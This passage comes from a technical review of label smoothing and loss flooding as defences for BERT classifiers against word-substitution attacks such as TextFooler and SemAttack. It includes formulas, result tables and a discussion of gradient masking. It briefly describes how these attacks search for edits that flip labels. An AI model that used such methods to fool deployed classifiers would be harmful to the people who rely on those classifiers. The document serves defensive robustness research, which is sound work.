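where $y_k$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. The true class also receives its share of $\alpha$, so its target is $1 - \alpha + \alpha/K$. One would get the same target on average by replacing the label, with probability $\alpha$, by a class drawn at random.

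The loss is still the cross-entropy, now summed over all classes: $L = -\sum_k q_k \log p_k$. Because $\log p_k = z_k - \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$ and the targets sum to 1,

$$L = \log\sum_j e^{z_j} - \sum_k q_k z_k, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - q_k.$$

With ordinary labels the derivative for the true class is $p_y - 1$, which never reaches zero. With smoothed labels it reaches zero when $p_k = q_k$. The ratio of the true class's probability to that of any wrong class is then $(1-\alpha+\alpha/K)$ divided by $\alpha/K$, and the difference between their logits is the logarithm of that ratio:

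$$z_y - z_k = \ln\frac{K(1-\alpha)+\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

| Classes | α | Target for true class | Logit gap | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 95.0% | 2.94 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 77.5% | 1.24 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 66.3% | 1.77 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90.0% | 9.11 | 1.01 |

The last row is the original ImageNet setting, in which the gap between the logits can still grow large. The rows with α = 0.45 use the much stronger smoothing that Yang, Roth and colleagues (2022) chose for BERT in *In and Out-of-Domain Text Adversarial Robustness via Label Smoothing*.

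For two classes, the derivative with respect to the true class's logit shows how training behaves on either side of the target:

| Logit gap | Ordinary label | α = 0.1 | α = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.500 | −0.450 | −0.275 |
| 1.24 | −0.225 | −0.175 | 0 |
| 2.94 | −0.050 | 0 | +0.175 |
| 8 | −0.0003 | +0.050 | +0.225 |

A negative value means that gradient descent raises the logit, and a positive value means that it lowers it.

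Trained networks follow the formula quite closely. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, measured the range of the logits in image classifiers. Without smoothing, the logits ran from about −5 to 15. With α = 0.1 they ran from −0.55 to 4.5, and with α = 0.5 from −0.30 to 2.2. For ten classes, the formula gives a gap of 4.5 at α = 0.1 and 2.4 at α = 0.5.

Weight decay reduces the gap further. *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing* (Guo, Ross and colleagues, 2024) solves a simplified model in which each training example's features can take any values, and finds that weight decay has the same effect on the gap as a larger α. With two classes and weight decay equivalent to adding 0.05 to α, the gap is 3.66 for ordinary labels and 2.51 for α = 0.1. An ordinary BERT classifier trained with weight decay therefore also has a finite optimal gap, though usually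 a larger one than with label smoothing.

### One target for each example

The lowest possible loss in the table is the entropy of the smoothed label, and no model can get below it. For two classes and α = 0.45 it is

$$-0.775\ln 0.775 - 0.225\ln 0.225 \approx 0.53.$$

This floor isn't comparable with a flood level, because flooding uses the loss measured against the ordinary label. A model that gives the true class a probability of 77.5% has an ordinary loss of $-\ln 0.775 \approx 0.25$.

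More importantly, smoothing sets a target for every training example, while flooding sets one for the batch average. In the earlier batch, the losses of 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.37 already average 0.1, which is the flood level. Smoothing with α = 0.19 still lowers the probability of the correct label for the first three examples and raises it for the fourth, because each has a target of 90.5%.

Smoothing is thus closer to iFlood, the variant that applies the flood level to each example. For two classes, the methods have the same optimum when $b = -\ln(1 - \alpha/2)$, but they differ in how strongly they correct an overconfident prediction. When the model gives the true class a probability of 99%, iFlood flips the sign of the ordinary gradient, which leaves a derivative of +0.01. Smoothing with a target of 0.905 gives 0.99 − 0.905 = +0.085. As confidence approaches 100%, iFlood's correction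 approaches zero, but smoothing's does not.

Label smoothing does not guarantee that the model will produce the target probability on a new text. The targets apply to the training examples, and the model uses the same parameters for all of them, so the optimiser may not reach every target even on those examples.

### Adversarial label smoothing

Goibert and Dohmatob (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, asked which smoothed label would be hardest for the current model. Among all labels that leave the true class at least $1-\alpha$, the one with the highest loss puts the whole share α on the class with the smallest logit:

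$$q = (1-\alpha)\,y + \alpha\,y^{\text{worst}}.$$

Training on these labels is called adversarial label smoothing. "Adversarial" refers to the choice of label. The method does not alter any inputs, so it takes about as long as ordinary training.

With two classes, the least likely class is the wrong one whenever the model is right. At α = 0.45, the target is then 55% for the true class and 45% for the other, which corresponds to a logit gap of only 0.20. The lowest possible loss for this target is 0.688, just below the 0.693 from predicting 50% for each class. If the model is wrong, the true class has the smallest logit and receives both the 55% and the 45%, so its target is 100%, as it would be without smoothing. The true class's target therefore drops from 100% to 55% when the model's prediction changes from wrong to right.

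With more than two classes, the adversarial target gives all of α to the least likely class, but once that class gains probability, another becomes the least likely and receives α instead. The loss is convex in the logits and treats all wrong classes alike, so it has a minimum where the true class has probability $1-\alpha$ and each other class has $\alpha/(K-1)$. Uniform smoothing has the same optimum if its α is $K/(K-1)$ times as large. Adversarial smoothing at α = 0.45 corresponds to uniform smoothing at 0.9 for two classes and 0.6 for four. Comparing the two methods at the same α therefore partly compares different smoothing strengths.

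Definitions of ordinary label smoothing also vary. The version Goibert and Dohmatob call "standard" spreads α over only the wrong classes, so with two classes, their α = 0.2 is equivalent to α = 0.4 in the formula above.

### Smoothing as a penalty on confidence

One can rewrite the smoothed loss as the ordinary loss plus a penalty. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MaxSup*, give it in this form:

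$$L = -\log p_y + \alpha\Bigl(z_y - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k z_k\Bigr).$$

For two classes with logit gap $m$, the penalty is $\alpha m/2$. It grows without limit as the gap grows, while the ordinary loss only falls towards zero, so their sum has a minimum at a finite gap.

The penalty always lowers the true class's logit, even when the model misclassifies the example. Zhou and colleagues call this part of the penalty error amplification, because taken alone it widens the wrong class's lead. The full gradient still raises the true logit, but more weakly. If the true class has a probability of 30% and α = 0.45, the derivative is −0.475, compared with −0.70 without smoothing. Their alternative, MaxSup, penalises the largest logit, whichever class it belongs to.

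An older relative penalises confidence without looking at the label. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, subtracted a multiple of the prediction's entropy from the loss:

$$L = -\log p_y - \beta H(p), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_k p_k\log p_k.$$

Entropy is highest when all classes are equally likely and zero when one class has all the probability. Both methods penalise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the prediction $p$ and the uniform distribution $u$, which depends on the order of its arguments. Smoothing uses $D_{KL}(u\,\|\,p)$, and the entropy penalty uses $D_{KL}(p\,\|\,u)$. The second can never exceed $\ln K$, so it only very weakly pushes a model that is already extremely confident towards $u$.

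Label smoothing and the confidence penalty can still lead to much the same confidence. For two classes, setting the derivative of the penalised loss to zero gives $\beta\,p_y\,m = 1$. With β = 1, the gap $m$ is 1.28 and the confidence is 78%, almost the same as smoothing with α = 0.45. With β = 0.1, the gap is 10. Pereyra and colleagues also tried a version that applies the penalty only when the entropy falls below a threshold. Like flooding, this version leaves early training alone, but its threshold applies to each prediction.

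### Why smoothing might help against attacks

Suppose a positive and a negative review lie some distance apart in the space of word vectors. An ordinary model might have a logit gap of 8 in favour of the correct class for each review, so the gap must change by 16 between them. With label smoothing at α = 0.45, it needs to change by only about 2.5. The average slope is more than six times gentler, so a small change to the input should move the logits less.

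Smoothing also changes how the network arranges its examples. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, studied the features that image classifiers feed into their last layer and treated that layer's weights for each class as a template. Up to terms that are roughly the same for all classes, a larger logit means a smaller distance between the features and that template. Fixing the logit gaps therefore encourages each example to lie close to its own template and equally far from the others. In their plots, the training examples of each class formed broad clouds with ordinary labels and tight clusters with α = 0.1.

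Guo, Ross and colleagues measured the spread of features within classes relative to the spread between classes. On three image datasets, this ratio ended lower with label smoothing. Multiplying all features by a constant would not change the ratio, so the tightening is more than a change of scale. If the clusters are compact and well separated, an edit may have to move an example further to push it into another class.

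This argument has limits. Müller and colleagues found that a cluster that was tight on training images spread towards the centre on validation images. The same may happen with attacked texts, which are also new to the model. In two-class tasks such as sentiment classification, there is only one wrong template, so being equally far from all wrong templates adds nothing. A network can also produce tight clusters by responding very steeply to inputs between them, which is where an attacker searches.

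*Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck* (Kudo, 2025) argues instead that, if the model is flexible enough and no input appears with conflicting labels, smoothing leads towards outputs that keep information about the label and discard the rest. In Kudo's experiments, smoothed models were also insensitive to input factors that carry no information about the label. This would help against synonym substitution if the choice of synonym carried no such information, but in real reviews it often does. For example, "wonderful" and "wondrous" may mean nearly the same but occur in positive reviews at different rates.

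Goibert and Dohmatob argued more directly that smoothing widens the margin, the distance between the examples and the decision boundary. They reasoned that it penalises both overconfident and badly misclassified examples more heavily, which pushes the boundary into regions with little data, much as in a support vector machine. The formulas support the claim about overconfident examples, but not the one about misclassified examples. For a two-class example misclassified by a logit gap of 4, the ordinary loss is 4.02. Uniform smoothing with α = 0.45 reduces it to 3.12, and adversarial smoothing leaves it at 4.02.

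The comparison with support vector machines also has a problem. *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi, 2026) analyses linear classifiers, which compute a logit as a weighted sum of the input features. When a flat boundary can separate the training classes, training with ordinary labels approaches the support vector machine's solution, which is the boundary furthest from the nearest examples. Smoothing instead steers training towards the boundary that clusters the logits most tightly around their target. That boundary may classify new data better, but its minimum distance to the training examples cannot be larger than the support vector machine's.

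### Scale and margin

The gentler slope in the example of the two reviews does not move the decision boundary. If the logits change evenly from one review to the other, the boundary is halfway between them for both models. Like the smoother loss of Flooding-X, the gentler slope may only reflect smaller logits, and rescaling all logits by the same positive factor does not change any prediction.

Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, put this into a formula. If the logits change roughly linearly near an input $x$, the smallest change to any one input value that can turn class $y$ into class $k$, when the attacker may change every value by that amount, is

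$$\epsilon \approx \frac{z_y - z_k}{\|\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_k\|_1}.$$

The numerator is the logit gap. The denominator, which they call the gradient gap, is the rate at which an attacker can close it. Some invented values show what smoothing might do:

| | Logit gap | Gradient gap | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 8 | 40 | 0.20 |
| All logits divided by 4 | 2 | 10 | 0.20 |
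| Gap falls more than gradient | 2 | 20 | 0.10 |
| Gradient falls more than gap | 2 | 5 | 0.40 |

Label smoothing sets the logit gap (the numerator) on the training data, but not the gradient gap (the denominator). If the gradient gap shrinks proportionally less than the logit gap, the input ends up nearer the boundary and the model is easier to fool. Goibert and Dohmatob's version of this condition has 1 in place of the logit gap, so it includes the benefit of a smaller gradient gap but omits the harm from a smaller logit gap.

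The same ratio appears in robustness guarantees. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) notes that a classifier is provably safe against changes up to its margin divided by its Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the margin can change. Rescaling the logits multiplies both by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same.

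Shafahi and colleagues measured both parts of the ratio on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Adversarial training shrank the gradient gap much more than the logit gap. Smoothing alone, with a strong α of 0.75, also shrank both, but the logit gap shrank so much that it cancelled the benefit of the smaller gradient gap, and robustness fell very slightly.

Robustness therefore improves only if the boundary moves relative to the inputs. In a linear classifier without a constant term, this means changing the direction of the weights, since their overall length only scales the logits. Goibert and Dohmatob's toy problem illustrates this with two features. The label shifts the first by 1 in either direction and the second by 0.25, and the features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. Equal weights give the best clean accuracy, 86.8%. An attacker who can shift each feature by 0.25 can cancel the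 second feature's signal, and accuracy falls to 74.9%. A classifier that ignores the second feature has lower clean accuracy, 84.1%, but higher accuracy under attack, 77.3%. Doubling or halving all the weights changes none of these figures.

In simulations with 10 and 100 features, Goibert and Dohmatob found that adversarial smoothing gave more weight to the stronger features and did better under attack. However, Beck and colleagues' theorem implies that this advantage should vanish with unlimited data. For normally distributed features like these, any convex loss with a single minimum leads to the same weight direction, which is the one with the best clean accuracy. Adversarial smoothing with α below 0.5 has such a loss, so the simulated gain must have come from limited training data or from stopping before the optimum.

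In Beck and colleagues' simulations, the direction of the weight vector shifted abruptly between α = 0 and small positive values, then stayed nearly constant, while its length continued to depend on α. This suggests that raising α further mostly changes the scale of the weights. BERT's features can change during training, which their linear analysis does not cover, so a larger α could have other effects in BERT.

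Word substitutions do not require the linear approximation. If the logit gap is $m$ on the original text and $m'$ on the edited one, the label flips when the drop $m - m'$ exceeds $m$. In the earlier example, the edit moves the gap from 8 to −4, so the drop is 1.5 times the original gap. Dividing all logits by 4 leaves that ratio unchanged. A smoothed model is more robust to this edit only if the ratio falls below 1.

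Smoothing alone does little to ensure this, because it sets targets only for the original training texts, not for edited versions of them. Shafahi and colleagues saw the same weakness with images and added random noise to the training inputs, so that the smoothed targets also applied to slightly altered images. The combination reduced the gradient gap far more than smoothing alone, and robustness rose sharply. The equivalent for text would be to train on reworded sentences with smoothed labels as well. Yang, Roth and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on the ordinary training texts and left the combination with adversarial training and a theoretical explanation to future work.

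## Experiments by the methods' proponents

Liu and colleagues reported the main tests of flooding against text attacks in their 2022 Flooding-X paper. Yang and colleagues posted their tests of label smoothing the same year and published them in 2023. A later study, which shares five authors with the Flooding-X paper, tested both methods in the same set-up.

### Flooding-X and adversarial training

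Liu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base, the smaller of the two original BERT models, on IMDB, SST-2, AG News and two datasets of text pairs, QNLI and MRPC. The QNLI task is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and the MRPC task is to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. MRPC is by far the smallest dataset, with 3,700 training pairs. They trained every model for ten epochs and attacked the version from the last epoch, which ruled out selecting the checkpoint that best withstood the attacks. They attacked the whole test set for SST-2 and MRPC, and a random sample of 800 texts for the other three datasets.

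Accuracy under TextFooler, in percent, came out as follows:

| Dataset | Plain BERT | Best adversarial training | Flooding | Flooding-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 24.5 | 29.5 (FreeLB) | 39.5 | 40.5 |
| AG News | 20.5 | 39.7 (TAVAT) | 38.8 | 42.4 |
| SST-2 | 10.8 | 19.6 (TAVAT) | 26.4 | 34.9 |
| QNLI | 5.3 | 28.1 (PGD) | 24.8 | 27.9 |
| MRPC | 6.4 | 8.2 (FreeLB) | 15.9 | 19.9 |

On SST-2, Flooding-X more than triples plain BERT's accuracy under attack and beats the best adversarial training method by 15 points. The test set has about 1,800 texts, so the random choice of texts would rarely produce a difference of more than 3 points.

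Flooding-X wins 12 of the 15 comparisons with adversarial training when BERT-Attack and TextBugger are included. PGD, with five steps per update, does at least as well in the other three. On QNLI, PGD is level with Flooding-X under TextFooler and 4.3 points ahead under TextBugger, and on AG News it is 5.4 points ahead under BERT-Attack. With 800 texts, differences of up to about 4.5 points could easily be chance, and only the AG News lead is larger than that, by a little.

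Liu and colleagues report that flooding works better on small datasets, which a network memorises more easily. Their results support this when Flooding-X is compared with adversarial training, but not when it is compared with plain BERT. Flooding-X gained 22.6 points over plain BERT on QNLI, one of the largest datasets, and 13.5 on the smaller MRPC. It stands out on MRPC largely because adversarial training achieved so little there.

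They also report that attacks needed more queries against Flooding-X. On SST-2, for example, TextFooler needed 150 queries per text instead of 112. The query counts add little to the accuracy figures, because an attack stops when the label flips and otherwise works through all its candidates. A model that survives more often will therefore usually receive more queries.

One pattern in the results is odd. Flooding-X is just flooding with a particular way of choosing $b$, yet it beat plain flooding on every dataset under every attack. For plain flooding, Liu and colleagues searched $b$ in steps of 0.01 and reported the best result per dataset, so the search should have found a model about as robust. There are several possible explanations:

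- They may have defined "best" by clean accuracy, as Ishida and colleagues did.
- Robustness may change sharply between neighbouring values of $b$.
- Two runs with the same $b$ may simply differ.

Gradient accordance only narrows the flood level $b$ to a range, and the Flooding-X paper doesn't state how the final value was chosen. If it was chosen by accuracy under attack on the test set, the reported Flooding-X figures are somewhat too high.

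Repeated training runs would help to settle this, but Liu and colleagues give one figure per model, with no measure of spread. They do so even though flooding makes BERT less consistent from run to run.

The change in robustness during training is better evidence that flooding itself has an effect. On SST-2, Flooding-X was about as robust after five epochs as ordinary fine-tuning was after ten, and its accuracy under attack rose steeply from epoch 7. Liu and colleagues attribute the rise to most batches' losses falling below the flood level. Flooding changes nothing before that point, so its effect should appear late. A developer who stops after three or four epochs might therefore see little of it.

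The size of Flooding-X's lead over adversarial training also depends on how well the baselines worked. *Characterizing the Impacts of Instances on Robustness* (Zheng, Xi and colleagues, 2023), the study with the five shared authors, reports 29.4% for FreeLB on SST-2 under TextFooler, compared with only 15.4% in the Flooding-X experiments. Using the 2023 figure reduces the lead on SST-2 from 15.3 points to 5.5. On AG News, the two papers' results for FreeLB agree to within a point.

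### Label smoothing on BERT and DistilBERT

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT, for three epochs with ordinary labels or with labels smoothed at α = 0.45. They used SST-2, MR, AG News, a two-class version of Yelp, and SNLI, in which the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They attacked 1,000 random test texts per dataset, except for SST-2, whose test set has only 872. They did not include adversarial training as a baseline.

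For BERT on SST-2, smoothing cut TextFooler's success rate from 96.4% to 88.9% and SemAttack's from 86.4% to 54.1%. On Yelp, SemAttack's rate fell from 93.6% to 36.2%. On SNLI, TextFooler's hardly moved, from 96.5% to 96.2%. Converted to accuracy under attack, in percent, the results for BERT are:

| BERT, α = 0 → α = 0.45 | TextFooler | BAE | SemAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 3.3 → 10.2 | 39.4 → 42.9 | 12.5 → 42.3 |
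| MR | 6.3 → 6.7 | 32.0 → 32.5 | 14.2 → 19.8 |
| AG News | 11.1 → 21.3 | 23.9 → 35.2 | 44.9 → 65.8 |
| Yelp | 0.7 → 6.9 | 43.6 → 53.6 | 6.3 → 62.4 |
| SNLI | 3.1 → 3.4 | 22.4 → 22.5 | 0.8 → 7.2 |

Every entry rises, but the black-box gains on MR and SNLI are too small to distinguish from chance. AG News benefits most consistently. For BAE on AG News, Yang and colleagues loosened the limit on how far an edit may change the meaning, so the BAE column isn't comparable across datasets. Smoothing may have helped more consistently on AG News than on SNLI because a news story usually contains many words that point to its topic, while a single word can turn an implication into a contradiction. The experiments do not test this explanation.

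Smoothing also raised DistilBERT's accuracy under TextFooler, from 3.3% to 9.2% on SST-2 and from 9.4% to 24.1% on AG News, but slightly lowered it on MR, from 4.2% to 3.4%. Yang and colleagues also tested ALBERT, a version of BERT that reuses the same parameters in every layer. Smoothing lowered its accuracy under BAE on SST-2 from 36.9% to 32.5%, but raised its accuracy under TextFooler on AG News from 21.2% to 40.9%, the largest black-box gain in the study.

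The amount of smoothing needed seems to depend on the task. On AG News, α = 0.1 cut TextFooler's success rate against BERT from 88.3% to 78.4%, and α = 0.45 lowered it only slightly further, to 77.5%. On SST-2, α = 0.1 achieved about a quarter of the reduction that α = 0.45 did. Raising α above 0.45 brought no further improvement.

Adversarial label smoothing performed about as well as the standard version. At α = 0.45 on AG News, its accuracy was 21.0% under TextFooler, 33.8% under BAE and 68.8% under SemAttack. On SNLI, all three figures were within half a point of those for standard smoothing. Since the adversarial version at this α amounts to standard smoothing with a higher α (0.6 with four classes, about 0.68 with three), one would expect similar results if robustness levels off above 0.45.

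The benefit was much smaller when Yang and colleagues trained a model on one dataset and attacked it on another. For BERT trained on SST-2 and attacked on Yelp, smoothing raised accuracy under SemAttack from 3.9% to 29.4%, less than half the gain for a model trained on Yelp, and under TextFooler from 0.4% to 1.6%. When the model was trained on MR and attacked on SST-2, accuracy under TextFooler stayed at 8.3%. When it was trained on SNLI and attacked on MNLI, a similar dataset with more varied sources, the gains under all three attacks were below 1.5 points. Smoothing sets its targets on the training texts, so a weaker effect on unfamiliar text is unsurprising, but deployed classifiers are often used on such text.

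Yang and colleagues describe their in-domain results as averages of three random runs, with a standard deviation below 2%. Most likely, each run attacked the same trained model on a new random sample of texts, except on SST-2, where every run used all 872 texts. On SST-2, the clean accuracy of ordinary BERT corresponds to exactly 802 texts out of 872, and TextFooler's success rate to exactly 773 out of 802. The smoothed model's figures correspond to 803 out of 872 and 714 out of 803. The SST-2 results for BAE, SemAttack and DistilBERT also match whole numbers of texts. Averages over separately trained models would rarely do this so consistently. If the runs did share one trained model, the standard deviation does not include the variation between training runs.

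### Larger gains against attacks that use gradients

Smoothing helped far more against SemAttack, a white-box attack, than against the two black-box attacks. It also helped far more against a second white-box attack, which uses gradients to learn a probability for each possible substitute word and then samples texts from those probabilities. Under this attack, smoothing raised BERT's accuracy from 1.5% to 15.7% on SST-2 and from 1.3% to 29.5% on AG News.

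This looks like a bonus, but it should make one suspicious. A white-box attacker can always ignore the gradients and run a black-box attack. The relevant figure for such an attacker is therefore the lowest accuracy under any of the four attacks:

| Dataset | Ordinary BERT | Smoothed BERT |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 1.5 (second white-box attack) | 10.2 (TextFooler) |
| AG News | 1.3 (second white-box attack) | 21.3 (TextFooler) |
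| Yelp | 0.1 (second white-box attack) | 6.9 (TextFooler) |
| SNLI | 0.8 (SemAttack) | 3.4 (TextFooler) |

On all four datasets, the most damaging attack on ordinary BERT is a white-box one, while the most damaging attack on smoothed BERT is TextFooler, which has access only to the model's output probabilities. On Yelp, the smoothed model's 62.4% accuracy under SemAttack is weak evidence of robustness, because TextFooler reduces its accuracy to 6.9%. The comparison is rough because the attacks allow somewhat different substitutes. Still, gradient masking is a likely explanation when attacks with more information do less damage.

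SemAttack's design suggests how this could happen. Wang and colleagues look for a shift $e$ in the word vectors that minimises

$$\|e\| + c\,\max\Bigl(z_y - \max_{k \ne y} z_k,\; -\kappa\Bigr).$$

The first term keeps the shift small. The second rewards closing the logit gap, and $\kappa$ sets how far past the decision boundary the attack aims. Dividing all the model's logits by 4 changes no predictions, but it cuts the reward for closing the gap to a quarter until the label flips. With the same $c$, the search then favours smaller shifts and may stop before it reaches a different word. Smoothing shrinks the logit gap in much the same way, and Yang and colleagues do not mention adjusting $c$ for it.

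Neither they nor Liu and colleagues adapted any attack to the defence. The gains under TextFooler are more credible than the others, but TextFooler also relies on the model's probabilities, so those gains could also overstate the improvement.

### Less fluent attack texts

Yang and colleagues also checked the quality of the texts that fooled each model. They measured fluency by GPT-2's perplexity, which is higher when the language model predicts the text less well. For TextFooler on SST-2, smoothing raised perplexity from 400 to 448 and the average number of added grammar errors from 0.33 to 0.38. It lowered similarity to the original, on a scale where 1 means identical, from 0.800 to 0.779. The changes with BAE were in the same direction but smaller, and perplexity rose only from 301 to 305.

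Proponents conclude that label smoothing makes weaknesses harder to find. That is fair, but it applies whether the model has become more robust or its probabilities have stopped guiding the attack. If the probabilities no longer indicate which words to change, the attacker edits the wrong ones and the text gets worse.

Some of the blocked attacks were invalid because they changed the meaning of the text. In one of their examples, BAE fooled ordinary BERT, but not the smoothed model, by replacing "half-baked" with "warm" in "at once half-baked and overheated". Such cases are common. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) combined human ratings of individual word swaps with a probability calculation and estimated that 96 to 99% of the attacks they analysed on BERT did not preserve meaning. Part of any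 gain in accuracy under attack may therefore come from resisting edits that change the meaning.

### Comparing the two methods

Two datasets and one attack appear in both main studies:

| TextFooler | Undefended | Defended | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, Flooding-X | 10.8 | 34.9 | 24.1 |
| SST-2, label smoothing | 3.3 | 10.2 | 6.9 |
| AG News, Flooding-X | 20.5 | 42.4 | 21.9 |
| AG News, label smoothing | 11.1 | 21.3 | 10.2 |

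Flooding-X gained two to three and a half times as much as label smoothing. However, Yang and colleagues' smoothed model was no more robust than Liu and colleagues' undefended one on SST-2, and only slightly more robust on AG News. The studies used different numbers of epochs and different test texts, which can matter as much as the defence itself, so the table can't establish that flooding is better.

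Zheng and colleagues compared the methods directly, although they applied them to only part of the training data. During an ordinary training run, they used PGD to perturb the word vectors of each training text and recorded the resulting loss. Texts whose loss stayed low they called robust. Training on only the most robust half of SST-2 gave 23.9% accuracy under TextFooler, compared with 6.1% for the full set and 4.7% for the least robust half. They also found that the model fits the robust texts very quickly, and suspected that it becomes overconfident before it has learned all it could from them. They therefore applied flooding or label smoothing to the robust texts and the ordinary loss to the rest. Under TextFooler, this gave:

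| Dataset | Fine-tuning | Best adversarial training | Flooding | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 6.1 | 29.4 | 46.8 | 47.3 |
| QQP (pairs of questions) | 20.8 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 44.5 |
| AG News | 14.7 | 36.0 | 76.6 | 79.4 |

Label smoothing is slightly ahead here, but flooding led by 46.0% to 41.4% in another of the paper's experiments, which treated half of the SST-2 training texts this way. The two losses are very different but give similar results, which suggests that the benefit comes from limiting confidence rather than from something specific to flooding, such as its alternating steps. These results do not show whether limiting confidence makes the model more robust or only makes it harder for attacks to search.

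The gains are far larger than in the earlier studies, especially on AG News. However, the main comparison does not include a model trained with flooding or smoothing on all the training texts, so it is unclear how much the selection contributes. Selecting the texts also requires running PGD on the training set, which offsets some of the reduction in computation that made these methods attractive.

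All these experiments used BERT-base or smaller models related to it. Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, later tested both methods on newer classifiers with up to 567 million parameters, about five times as many as BERT-base. They left generative language models to future work. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, applied label smoothing to generative models, but to improve calibration rather than resistance to attacks.

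## Independent re-tests, alone and with adversarial training

Independent researchers have had more success with label smoothing than with flooding. In their tests, smoothing usually raised accuracy under attack by a few points and sometimes by more than ten. Flooding alone helped in some tests and hurt in others, although Liu and colleagues had reported a gain of 24 points for Flooding-X on SST-2 under TextFooler. Flooding did better when added to adversarial training and against one white-box attack.

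### Flooding alone on SST-2

The first contrary result came from Zhu and Rao (2023), in *Exploring Robust Overfitting for Pre-trained Language Models*. They fine-tuned BERT on SST-2 at three flood levels, which they took from the Flooding-X paper, and attacked the models with TextFooler:

| Flood level | Accuracy under TextFooler | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 | 92.0 |
| 0.0125 | 4.9 | 91.8 |
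| 0.025 | 7.5 | 91.8 |
| 0.05 | 4.1 | 92.0 |

Of the 872 texts in their test set, the ordinary model still classified 61 correctly after the attack, and the worst flooded model classified 36. The figures show no trend with the flood level, and each comes from a single training run, so they do not establish that flooding does harm, but they do rule out a large benefit in this set-up. At the 34.9% that Liu and colleagues reported, a flooded model would have classified about 300 texts correctly after the attack.

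These flood levels are low. A loss of 0.05 on an example corresponds to a probability of about 95% for the true class, which is also the target that label smoothing sets at α = 0.1 with two classes. On SST-2, α = 0.1 gave Yang, Roth and colleagues only about a quarter of the benefit of α = 0.45, so a small effect at b = 0.05 would not be surprising. If Liu and colleagues did use levels in this range, their large gains are harder to explain.

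### Robust overfitting

Zhu and Rao were mainly interested in robust overfitting, a problem with adversarial training in which the loss on attacked test data rises while the loss on attacked training data keeps falling. Rice and colleagues (2020) had already found it in image classifiers, where it begins once the learning rate drops.

To look for robust overfitting in BERT, Zhu and Rao trained it on SST-2 for 100 epochs with three forms of adversarial training: FreeLB, TAVAT and InfoBERT, which adds two penalties based on information theory. Each method used ten attack steps per update. Zhu and Rao measured the loss under a ten-step PGD attack on the word vectors. This loss fell to almost zero on the training texts within a few epochs, but rose throughout training on the test texts.

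They attributed this to memorisation and tested the explanation in two ways. First, they attacked the training texts from new random starting points. The models trained with FreeLB and TAVAT still classified almost all of these texts correctly, although they did much worse on attacked test texts. Second, they increased the number of attack steps. Beyond about ten steps, the number used in training, loss on the training texts rose sharply and accuracy fell.

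A rising loss is not the same as falling accuracy, however. Suppose a model gets eight of ten attacked texts right and two wrong, first with a logit gap of 2 on every text and later with a gap of 8:

| Logit gap on every text | Loss when right | Loss when wrong | Average loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.127 | 2.127 | 0.53 | 80% |
| 8 | 0.0003 | 8.0003 | 1.60 | 80% |

The loss triples because the model has become more confident in its mistakes, but it makes no more of them. Part of what Zhu and Rao measured may be the same growing overconfidence. Yang, Liu and He, who studied a faster form of adversarial training, found that accuracy under TextFooler rose rapidly early in training and was still rising towards 30 epochs. It then declined slightly on IMDB alone, which they attributed to overfitting. A model's resistance to word substitutions can evidently keep improving for many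 epochs, even if its loss under PGD might suggest otherwise.

Dropout and weight decay, two standard remedies for overfitting, did little. When Zhu and Rao used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, the test loss under attack still rose at rates up to 0.4. At rates of 0.7 and above, the loss fell, but accuracy stayed low throughout. They also varied the strength of weight decay from 0.01 to 100. Small values had almost no effect, and large ones reduced accuracy without stopping the rise in loss.

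### Flooding added to adversarial training

When flooding is combined with adversarial training, the flood level applies to the loss on the perturbed inputs, so the model cannot fit every perturbed training example with full confidence.

At $b = 0.1$, flooding stopped the rise in attacked test loss for all three adversarial training methods. It also improved accuracy under PGD, so the benefit was more than a reduction in confidence. The same happened on AG News with DeBERTa, a later BERT-type model. When Zhu and Rao varied $b$ from 0 to 0.5 with FreeLB, the attacked test loss was lowest at 0.2. Higher values raised the loss overall, but it no longer grew during training. As $b$ increased, the models also stopped reaching full accuracy on their training data, which supports the memorisation account.

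Zhu and Rao cite two studies of image classifiers that have similar implications. Chen and colleagues (2021) reduced robust overfitting by adding learned smoothing to adversarial training. Yu and colleagues (2022) traced the problem to training examples that keep a small loss even under large perturbations. If those examples are the cause, setting a minimum loss is a natural remedy, although flooding applies that minimum to the batch average rather than to each example.

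The gains against real word substitutions were much less consistent. Zhu and Rao attacked the combined models with TextFooler, using BERT on SST-2 and DeBERTa on AG News, with b = 0.1 throughout:

| Accuracy under TextFooler | SST-2 | SST-2 with flooding | AG News | AG News with flooding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeLB | 8.9 | 11.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 |
| TAVAT | 14.6 | 11.2 | 25.6 | 21.1 |
| InfoBERT | 6.3 | 6.8 | 27.5 | 29.5 |

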